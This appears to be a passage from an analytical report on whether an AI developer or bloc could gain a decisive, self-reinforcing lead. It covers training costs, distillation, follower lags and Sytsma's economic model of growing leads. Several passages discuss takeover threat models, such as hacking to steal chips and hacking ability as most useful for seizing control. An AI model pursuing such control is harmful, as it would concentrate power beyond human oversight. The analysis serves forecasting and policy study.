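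The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the conclusion more convincing. It also measures how much faster people worked, while the calculation needs the increase in all research effort, including the use of chips. If AI makes people more productive but doesn't provide more chips for experiments, total effort rises by less than productivity does.

But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added about 17%, slightly more than the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

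The threshold is uncertain too. The assumed threefold growth in efficiency covers only the main stage of training, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate for all of the software, which is tenfold growth a year. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, *r* is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, *r* is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

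The calculation is good evidence that a strong, self-sustaining acceleration was not under way for most of 2025 and 2026. It is weaker evidence about the latest models, and it doesn't show how soon the loops might become strong enough. Forecasters in a METR pilot study in August 2025 thought a large speed-up was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%.

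Even a strong feedback loop might not improve every ability that a takeover requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the near future is more likely to bring faster progress in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. A company could then move years ahead at improving its algorithms but only months ahead at running factories or persuading voters. Hacking is a worrying narrow skill because a program can usually detect at once whether it has broken into another computer, and a company good enough at it could steal the use of some of the chips its research lacked.

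## What it costs to reach the front, and how fast rivals copy

A small developer can benefit from self-accelerating research only if it reaches the front before its rivals and stays there long enough for the acceleration to matter. Reaching the front depends mostly on money for chips, and how long the developer stays there depends on the follower's lag, which is the time rivals take to catch up.

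### The price of a leading model

Researchers measure the computing used to train a model in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI estimates this figure for many models and lists it beside their scores on its capabilities index. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert it to dollars by dividing the FLOP by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent. They assume chips run at 15 to 35% of their top speed in the main stage of training and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. The costs in the table use the middle of both ranges.

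| Model | Developer | Released | FLOP | Index score | Rough cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | $1.3 billion |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | $170 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | $11 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | $15 million |

Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and gives none for newer leading models such as GPT-5.5. Companies that own their chips will also have paid different amounts from those in the table. Still, the table shows that spending more isn't enough to take the lead. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much computing as GPT-5 and scored lower. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with little more than 1% of its computing.

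Developing a model costs much more than its final training run, because most of the computing goes to experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of that went to final runs. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, using accounts the companies published before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on computing in a year, about 23% of it on final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs. So even companies that trail the leaders spend well over $100 million a year on computing, not including researchers' pay.

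The leading companies have far greater resources. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, puts xAI's Colossus 2 first among those in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to invest 77% more than the year before. The $725 billion comes to about $2 billion a day, so a billion-dollar training run equals half a day's investment. Much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers, but the owners can move chips from customers to research when research matters more.

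### The falling price of a fixed ability

A small developer's best hope is that the computing needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls every year, as people find better algorithms and prepare better data. The rate is uncertain. Older estimates put the fall at about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a single scale, yields an estimate of about sixfold, and the highest estimates reach 60-fold.

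If a model costs $1 billion to train today, a small developer with $100,000 can't afford to train it until the price falls 10,000-fold. That takes log(10,000) / log(*f*) years if the price falls by a factor of *f* each year. Meanwhile, the leaders keep improving by about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until the run costs $100,000 | Points the front gains meanwhile |
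|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8.4 | 126 |
| 6-fold | 5.1 | 77 |
| 60-fold | 2.2 | 34 |

GPT-5 scored 150, 24 points higher than GPT-4's 126. So even on the fastest estimate, by the time the small developer trains its copy of today's best AI, the leaders' models will be further ahead of that copy than GPT-5 was of GPT-4. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait a little, but they would help the leaders too.

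To get in front instead, the small developer would need a 10,000-fold improvement that nobody else had. If the whole field improves sixfold a year, the developer would have to find, privately and all at once, what would take the field about five years. Byrnes expects roughly this from brain-like AI, and we can't use the prices of language models to test his claim.

Running an AI is much cheaper than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading AI by a year or less. A hobbyist can therefore run something close to last year's best AI, but somebody with a data centre has usually trained it first, and everybody else can download it too.

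Falling prices matter more if some abilities are dangerous at a fixed level, even when others have them too. If an AI of a certain quality could help design a plague, many small groups would eventually be able to afford it. They might do terrible damage without gaining control of anything, since larger developers would have had the same ability for years and could have used it to prepare defences.

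### What DeepSeek inherited

The most popular counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund. When DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, drew attention to the company's reported training figures of 2,788,000 chip-hours and an estimated $5,576,000. Meta had used 11 times as many hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek's model looked stronger. DeepSeek then trained V3 to reason through problems at length, producing R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that step cost $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model. Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs, but an analyst at Epoch AI found that implausible.

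The $6 million figure is probably accurate, but it covers only the final training run. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against treating it as the full cost of building such a model. If DeepSeek split its computing between experiments and final runs as MiniMax, Z.ai or OpenAI did, the total would be roughly $27 million to $63 million. That is still cheap for such a model, but far more than a hobbyist would spend.

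DeepSeek was also following OpenAI, which had announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The announcement included a graph showing that o1 performed better when it used more computing to answer. Forethought points out that even this announcement made similar systems much easier to reproduce. R1 followed within months. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the computing used for R1 at about a tenth of a speculative estimate for o1. DeepSeek saved computing partly through its own cleverness and partly because it knew in advance that the approach would work.

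The company did invent useful things, including a cheaper way to train reasoning and a design that lets a model keep track of long texts with less memory. It published both, so larger developers could use them with more chips. Most of the innovations it built on came from organisations with enormous resources. Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model, the rules for predicting how models improve with size, and reasoning models. Small developers have some reason to take bigger risks with new algorithms, since a failed run costs them less. But they have fewer chips for testing ideas at large scale, where some of the best ideas help most.

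Other low-budget successes have come from followers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Olmo 3, an open language model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, partly by learning from other models' outputs.

None of this put a small developer in front. Epoch AI found that every model to top its index since 2023 was American. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are harsher about R1, claiming that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, given how many people downloaded it. But they think newer Chinese models, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich, and this is a more serious kind of catching up.

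### How rivals copy

The easiest way for rivals to copy is to learn from published papers, gossip and what a product can do. Sometimes learning that something is possible is enough to make several companies work hard on it, as happened after o1. This information spares a follower many failed experiments, but the follower still has to do the training run, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend most of their computing on experiments, so they can't be getting all the answers from others.

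Companies also hire one another's staff, who bring what they know with them. Knowledge moves in both directions this way, but this may favour richer companies, which can offer higher salaries. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a better one, a method loosely called *distillation*. The follower asks the leader's AI many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1, using R1's answers to train smaller models made by Alibaba. The table includes only the parameters, or adjustable numbers, that a model uses at any one moment.

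| Model | Parameters in use | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model keeps most of its teacher's ability, and the smallest loses more than half. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough for this kind of training. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which may have totaled 100 billion tokens. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing the same on a smaller scale.

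Epoch AI weighs these channels against a tenfold disadvantage in computing, which is about what many Chinese and open developers face. It concludes that distillation might cut the computing a follower needs several-fold, but that reading and hiring help leaders and followers too evenly to close the rest of the gap. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold gap equals about 15 months of progress, or about eight months if distillation saves a factor of three. This estimate treats computing and efficiency as interchangeable, which isn't quite right, but the result is not far from measured lags.

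Distillation is also limited because it brings a follower close behind the leader but gives it no way to pass. A student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, and it tends to do better on the tests its makers had in mind than on other tasks. To reason well in unfamiliar settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, which takes more chips and a lot of engineering.

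Stealing a model would be faster than any of this, since the thief could skip the training run. But the thief would still need chips to run many copies, and would gradually fall behind again unless it could improve the model or steal the next one. Even if a leader guards against theft, customers can learn its secrets by asking the model questions.

### How long a lead lasts

The best evidence on the follower's lag comes from *open models*, whose parameters anyone can download, because many groups can test them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months. It averaged six months on a stricter test that requires the open model's score to be higher.

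| What researchers compared | Lag | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Open models on many tests, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models on many tests, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models on many tests, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open models on hacking, models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
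| Open models on hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open models on hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI for the British government. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short hacking problems, some suitable for a data analyst and some for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such tests.

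A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, 3.4 months after the closed model GPT-5.4 reached that score. But by then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and nobody can measure how long open models need to reach 60 until one does. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still well short of the strongest closed American models. AISI warns that the lag it measured doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

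The leader's nearest rivals are other large companies with closed models, and they catch up faster. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026. Half of them held it for about seven weeks or less. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, and no model since has led for 100 days.

Seven weeks is a little misleading, because companies often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so OpenAI was in front for more than six months straight. Judging by the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's tables, it led again for about seven months from April 2025, with four different models. Some changes in first place also reflected score differences too small to be meaningful. A company can therefore stay in first place for half a year, but its rivals were usually less than half a year behind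 during that time.

Kokotajlo thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive. An open developer's four-month lag is at the bottom of that range, and the gap between the leading companies looks smaller.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. A company that finishes a model in January and releases it in April has a three-month lead that doesn't appear in any public index. If open models match it four months after release, the true lag is seven months, or nearly 9 index points instead of 5. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low. Another reason is that open models do worse on tests with secret questions, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests.

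The 2026 releases include a real example of this problem. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing had already been using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch AI's tables list an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so the 17 changes of lead leave out one of the year's most important advances.

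OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently. It released the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users would get access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking ability. Rivals could therefore try to copy most of Astra's abilities almost at once, but not its advanced hacking, the ability most useful for seizing control.

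Both companies gave safety as the reason, but restricting access also prevents distillation, since rivals can't train on the answers of an AI they can't use. The company loses revenue, but it can limit the loss by selling its second-best AI and using the best one for its own research. Its rivals can do the same, so outsiders may misjudge both who is ahead and by how much.

Export controls limit access to chips but not to ideas. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how, in October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese developers have responded by smuggling chips, renting them abroad through cloud services and using the ones they have more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that calculates as fast as its unrestricted version but moves data more slowly. The controls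 haven't stopped Chinese companies from following within months, but they probably help keep them from leading. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

A government can use chip controls to help its country stay ahead of another, but these controls don't protect an American company from American rivals, which buy the same chips and hire from the same universities.

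### If progress speeds up tenfold

At 15 index points a year, a rival four months behind is 5 points behind. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points for open models, which is just over six months at this rate and so fits the stricter of the two lags better. Epoch AI later estimated the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which makes little difference. Now suppose AI takes over so much of the research that the front advances by 150 points a year.

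| Follower's lag after the speed-up | Gap in index points |
|---|---|
| 4 months, as before | 50 |
| 2 months | 25 |
| 1 month | 12.5 |
| 12 days, a tenth of what it was | 5 |

A 50-point gap is about twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Competitors today are commonly 5 points apart.

One argument for the lag staying at four months is that a rival that copied nothing would still go through the same speed-up four months after the leader, like the second car in Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. So the lag can stay constant without great effort at secrecy. For the lag to shrink to 12 days, the follower has to pick up the leader's discoveries ten times as fast as it does now.

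Kokotajlo expects rivals to copy machines slowly because people would be doing the copying, and the same reasoning applies to AI research. Employees need months to change jobs, and a company that wants more chips has to order them and wait. The leader could also keep its best AI for its own research and sell nothing that a rival could learn much from. Epoch AI expects the gap between companies to widen somewhat even if the leaders' advantage in chips stays the same, because companies with more chips can run more copies of the best AI on their own research.

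Davidson's answer that followers will also have AIs applies here too. A four-month-old AI can read a rival's papers, test its products and try out a thousand guesses about how they work.

A slow step that both sides share, such as training a model, holds back the leader as much as the follower. Suppose a follower now needs one month to work out what the leader did and three months to train a model. If AI makes only the first step ten times as fast, the lag falls to 3.1 months, and a leader improving ten times as fast would still be 39 points ahead. But the leader could hardly improve that fast if each of its own training runs also took three months, unless nearly all the gains came from changes made after training. If it has found a way to finish a run in nine days, a follower with similar chips can do the same once it learns how. The follower is at a particular disadvantage only in steps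 it has to take alone, such as getting access to the leader's ideas or finding enough chips.

The rate of progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, which allows a small test of whether lags grow when progress speeds up. With a constant lag, the gap in points should have nearly doubled too. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a test of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, on which an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first really capable open reasoning model arrived only four months after o1-preview. At those rates of progress, the gap would have shrunk from more than 8 index points to about 5, although the two cases aren't quite alike, since releasing the same kind of model is easier than matching its performance. Epoch AI's averages put the lag at three months up to October 2025 and four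 months since. Neither record shows lags growing much when progress sped up, but a doubling is much smaller than a tenfold speedup, and people did the copying throughout.

The lag probably won't change by the same amount for everyone. Companies with similar chips, similar staff and AIs only weeks apart should be able to shorten it a good deal, because they can often work out an idea for themselves once they know it exists. Developers that depend on downloading or distilling other people's models would struggle if the leaders stopped releasing them. A tenfold speed-up could therefore leave a handful of rich companies a few points apart and everyone else, including a basement project and most countries, 50 points behind.

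One of those companies could still pull far ahead if its rivals didn't copy faster. If the nearest rival stayed seven weeks behind while the leader gained 150 points a year, the gap would be 20 points, almost the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. We can't tell from an index of test scores whether that would be enough to control anyone.

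## A model of when an early lead grows and when it fades

A lead in AI could fade as rivals copy it, or it could grow as the leader earns money from it and buys more chips. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, works out the conditions for each outcome. His model compares two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, once AI can do any work that people can.

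A leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when its lead feeds on itself until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. The direction of the gap matters more than its size, so a leader that is twice as rich may have this advantage if the gap is widening by itself, while one that is ten times as rich doesn't have it if the gap is closing. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term covers only income, and Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer bloc could or would control a poorer one.

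### Three gaps that feed one another

The model follows a technology gap *x* (how productive each unit of work is), a deployment gap *z* (how much AI labour each economy uses) and a hardware gap *h* (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on). Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero therefore means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change at these yearly rates:

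d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λ*₁*x* + *β* × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)

d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *λ*₂*z* + *ρx* − *τ* × (*z* − *h*, if positive)

d*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *λ*₃*h* + *μy*

| Term | Meaning | Range simulated |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | The leader's head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
| *λ*₁ | The technology lead fades through copying (if negative) or reinforces itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
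| *β* | Running more AI teaches the leader how to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| *λ*₂ | The deployment lead fades as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *ρ* | Better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| *τ* | A shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *λ*₃ | The hardware lead fades as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *μ* | Higher income pays for more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

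The first equation uses the smaller of *z* and *h* because the leader can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run. In the last equation, *y* is the gap in income per person:

*y* = 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*)

Here *k* is the gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and machines. If investors respond at once, *k* rises to *x* + *z*, and the income gap is also *x* + *z*. If they respond slowly, the income gap takes years to reach that size. For example, when *x* + *z* is 1, the leader is at first twice as rich as the follower and eventually 2.7 times as rich. When hardware is scarce, *h* replaces *z* in the income equation.

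### The test for a growing lead

Setting *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* to zero shows what happens after the head start ends. If hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if *λ*₁ + *λ*₂ is negative and *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ is greater than *β* × *ρ*. When technology does not reinforce itself, both *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are negative, so the first condition always holds. The lead then grows if the product of the two cross-effects exceeds the product of the two decay rates.

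In the case Sytsma calls the development flywheel, both decay rates are 0.2 a year and both cross-effects are 0.9. The lead grows because the product of the cross-effects, 0.81, is larger than the product of the decay rates, 0.04. If the technology and deployment gaps are equal, each gains 0.9 of its size from the other every year and loses 0.2 through decay. Each gap therefore grows at a rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling one squares the ratio behind it. A leader who starts twice as rich would be four times as rich after about one year, 16 times after two, and 256 times after three.

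Hardware could not keep up with that, since in this case it would settle at less than a quarter of the deployment gap. Once hardware is scarce, the leader's gains have to take a slower route, in which income pays for hardware, hardware lets the leader run and learn from more AI, and better AI raises income. The lead now grows if

*β* × *μ* > *λ*₁ × (*λ*₃ + *μ*).

In the flywheel case, *μ* is 0.1 and *λ*₃ is −0.2, which gives 0.09 against 0.02. The lead still grows, but takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. The table applies both tests to Sytsma's four illustrative cases, assuming investors respond immediately.

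| Case | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall (leads decay quickly) | 0.005 against 0.063 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.023 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Doubles every 4.5 years |
| Intelligence explosion (*λ*₁ = 0.1) | 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Doubles every 5 years |

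In the "stable gap" case, the lead would grow if the leader could get all the hardware it wanted, and it fades only because hardware is scarce. But if the leader reinvests enough of its income, the same shortage protects its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford to catch up. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat.

In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he applies this to DeepSeek. An efficient model can close the gap in technology but not in data centres. He adds that China, which is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, might gain an advantage this way without the best models.

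Slow investment delays the growth of a lead but doesn't stop it. Neither test depends on how productive a single AI worker is, which the simulations vary from one to 16 times a person's productivity. A very productive AI worker makes everyone who uses it richer, so it doesn't by itself cause a lead to grow.

### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI that can replace people. Sytsma therefore drew each one at random from a range, with every value equally likely, and ran 500 simulations for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. He also counted how often the leader became a hundred times as rich as the follower within 20 years. If the two start out equally rich, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio in time.

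| Head start | Lead fades (fast / slow investment) | Lead grows, but less than a hundredfold | Lead reaches a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

About 20% of leads fade however long the head start is, because the stability tests don't depend on its length. A longer head start only helps a growing lead get further in 20 years. It helps a great deal in the 24-month runs, where, with an average draw, the head start alone makes the leader about seven times as rich before any feedback or decay.

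Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-reinforcing technology. Another 80 reached it through the hardware moat, and only two through the flywheel alone. Runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average, and the fastest took three. *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median of 14.5 years for the others.

The flywheel's cross-effects are usually strong enough to make a lead grow, but the flywheel is rare because hardware runs short. With *β* and *ρ* drawn evenly between 0 and 1, about 86% of the draws without self-reinforcing technology would pass the test for a growing lead if hardware were plentiful. In nearly all of these draws, hardware runs short well before the gap reaches a hundredfold.

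### What the percentages depend on

The shares depend on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. The range for *λ*₁ runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology reinforces itself in 62.5% of the draws. Any positive *λ*₁ makes a lead grow in this model, whatever the other numbers are. The lead grows in 80% of the runs, and in most of those it grows because of how the range was set. Splitting the runs by *λ*₁ is more informative, although the column totals are approximate because the draws were random.

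| Result after 20 years | Self-reinforcing technology (about 2,500 runs) | No self-reinforcement (about 1,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead fades | None | 56% |
| Lead grows, but less than a hundredfold | 22% | 38% |
| Lead reaches a hundredfold | 78% | 5% |

Someone who gives self-reinforcement a 20% chance and accepts the other ranges should expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time instead of 51%.

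The "growing" category can also include leads that barely change. Leaders whose advantage grew but missed the hundredfold mark were on average 1.3 times as rich as the follower at year 20. An average head start of three months alone makes a leader about 28% richer, so many of these leads can hardly have grown in two decades. A third category for leads that barely change would have been more informative.

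The top of the range for *λ*₁ is based on Eth and Davidson's estimate that software efficiency doubles every six months, which is growth of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this growth four times as fast, that half of the gain matters to the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of it. Multiplying the extra growth of 3 × 1.4 by 0.5 and 0.25 gives about 0.5.

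But this calculation adds a fixed amount to the gap each year, while in the equation *λ*₁ multiplies the gap, so a larger gap grows faster. The two agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If *λ*₁ stayed at 0.5 for 20 years, a 28% lead in technology would become a ratio with more than two thousand digits. Sytsma does point out that if copying sped up as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at some very large size.

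Research may also get harder. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplification, whereas the model here keeps *λ*₁ constant. *λ*₁ is also probably not positive yet, since Cunningham and colleagues find that AI's feedback loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Even if those loops become strong enough, *λ*₁ would stay negative if the follower also sped up and copied fast enough.

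The simulations may understate how quickly copying can shrink a lead. At −0.30, the fastest decay they include, a technology lead takes 2.3 years to halve. The range is based on studies of how quickly past research loses value, usually estimated at about 15% a year. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of a leader and a follower, separates copying from the follower's own research, so we can use it to calculate the rate of copying from the follower's lag. Suppose a follower stays four months behind the leader, as open models recently have, and gets half of its progress from copying. Copying must then close the gap at a rate of 1.5 a year, five times the fastest rate simulated. The rate would be as low as 0.30 only if 90% of the follower's progress came from its own research.

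*x* is meant to measure the know-how of a whole economy, which is probably harder to copy than AI models, so a slower rate may be right for blocs. But a steady yearly rate doesn't account for theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies can't currently stop a state from stealing their models, so a competitor that knows how to use and improve a stolen model might always be able to catch up.

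### Intervening late

Sytsma next took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the moment the leader became five times as rich as the follower. This time the follower tried one of two policies.

*Full-stack denial* slows the leader's research and limits its hardware. The medium version cuts *β* and *μ* by 20%, tightens the hardware bottleneck by 40%, lowers *λ*₁ by 0.04 and makes the hardware lead fade slightly faster. *Ecosystem containment* is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. Its medium version cuts *ρ* by 20% and *β* by 10%, and makes the deployment lead fade slightly faster. The weak versions make changes half as large, and the strong versions make changes 1.5 times as large.

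| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

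When technology reinforces itself, even strong denial usually fails, and in the runs that still reach the hundredfold gap, it delays that gap by only 1.3 years on average. This result depends heavily on how strong the policy is. Strong denial lowers *λ*₁ by 0.06, while the positive values drawn average 0.25, so *λ*₁ usually stays positive. A policy that crippled the leader's research could work much better.

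The high success rates without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 runs, and "avoided" means that the gap had not reached a hundredfold by year 20. Without the policy, those runs typically reached that gap at about 14.5 years, so a six-year delay is enough to count as a success. Under medium denial, 60% of them also ended with a gap below fiftyfold. That is better evidence that the policy worked, though a gap just below fiftyfold would still be enormous inequality.

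Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, in which strong denial works about 25% of the time if it starts early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial in those runs works about three times as often as weak denial even after the leader is five times as rich, and starting it a little later makes little difference.

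The follower would probably also struggle to carry out denial. In today's chip controls, the leader restricts the follower. To do the reverse, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, such as ASML's machines.

### Alliances, politics and control

The model has only two blocs, so the follower has no one with whom to form the kind of rival trading bloc that Davidson considers at Forethought. The two blocs don't trade goods, so the follower can't grow richer by buying what the leader's AI makes. The follower also can't attack the leader's data centres, and the leader's voters can't object to shutting others out. Most of these omissions probably make lasting dominance look more likely than it is.

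The model also assumes that nobody loses control of their AI, so it leaves out the disaster Yudkowsky fears most. A fading lead in these simulations would therefore not mean that the world was safe.

Sytsma treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, but considers imperfect substitution in an appendix. Suppose a country's AIs would do nine times as much work as its people if the two were interchangeable. Adding 10% more AI then raises the country's effective labour by about 9%. If AI is an imperfect substitute, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, the same increase raises effective labour by about 7.5%. Deploying more AI therefore still raises income, but by less. If some essential tasks still needed people, though, there would be a limit to how much a country could gain from more AI.

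### From blocs to companies and small projects

Sytsma says the model also applies to individual countries. Applying it to a company is harder because the gaps are in output per person. If a company with a thousand people produced a hundred times as much per person as the rest of the world, it would account for about 0.001% of world output. A bloc with half the world's people and the same gap would account for 99%.

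Some of the same feedback operates inside companies. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats AI as an asset whose value depends on how far ahead of competitors it is. Better models attract more users, whose feedback improves the models further, which is similar to the effect of *β* and *ρ* on a bloc. But even a market leader's model loses value quickly if the company doesn't keep pace with its competitors.

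A company is also likely to have a weaker reinvestment loop than a country. If customers keep most of the benefit of AI through lower prices, as they have with past innovations, the company can't spend that benefit on chips. But if those customers are a country's own people and businesses, the country can tax part of the benefit and invest the money in data centres. The hardware moat is therefore better evidence that a state or bloc would win than that a company would.

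A small project is worse off. If the technology equation is applied to total resources instead of resources per person, a project with one ten-thousandth of everyone else's hardware has an *h* of −9.2. Even with *β* at only 0.1, its hardware shortage reduces its technology lead by 0.92 a year. Self-reinforcement at the top of the range adds half of the lead each year, so the project would fall behind unless its technology was already more than six times as good as everyone else's.

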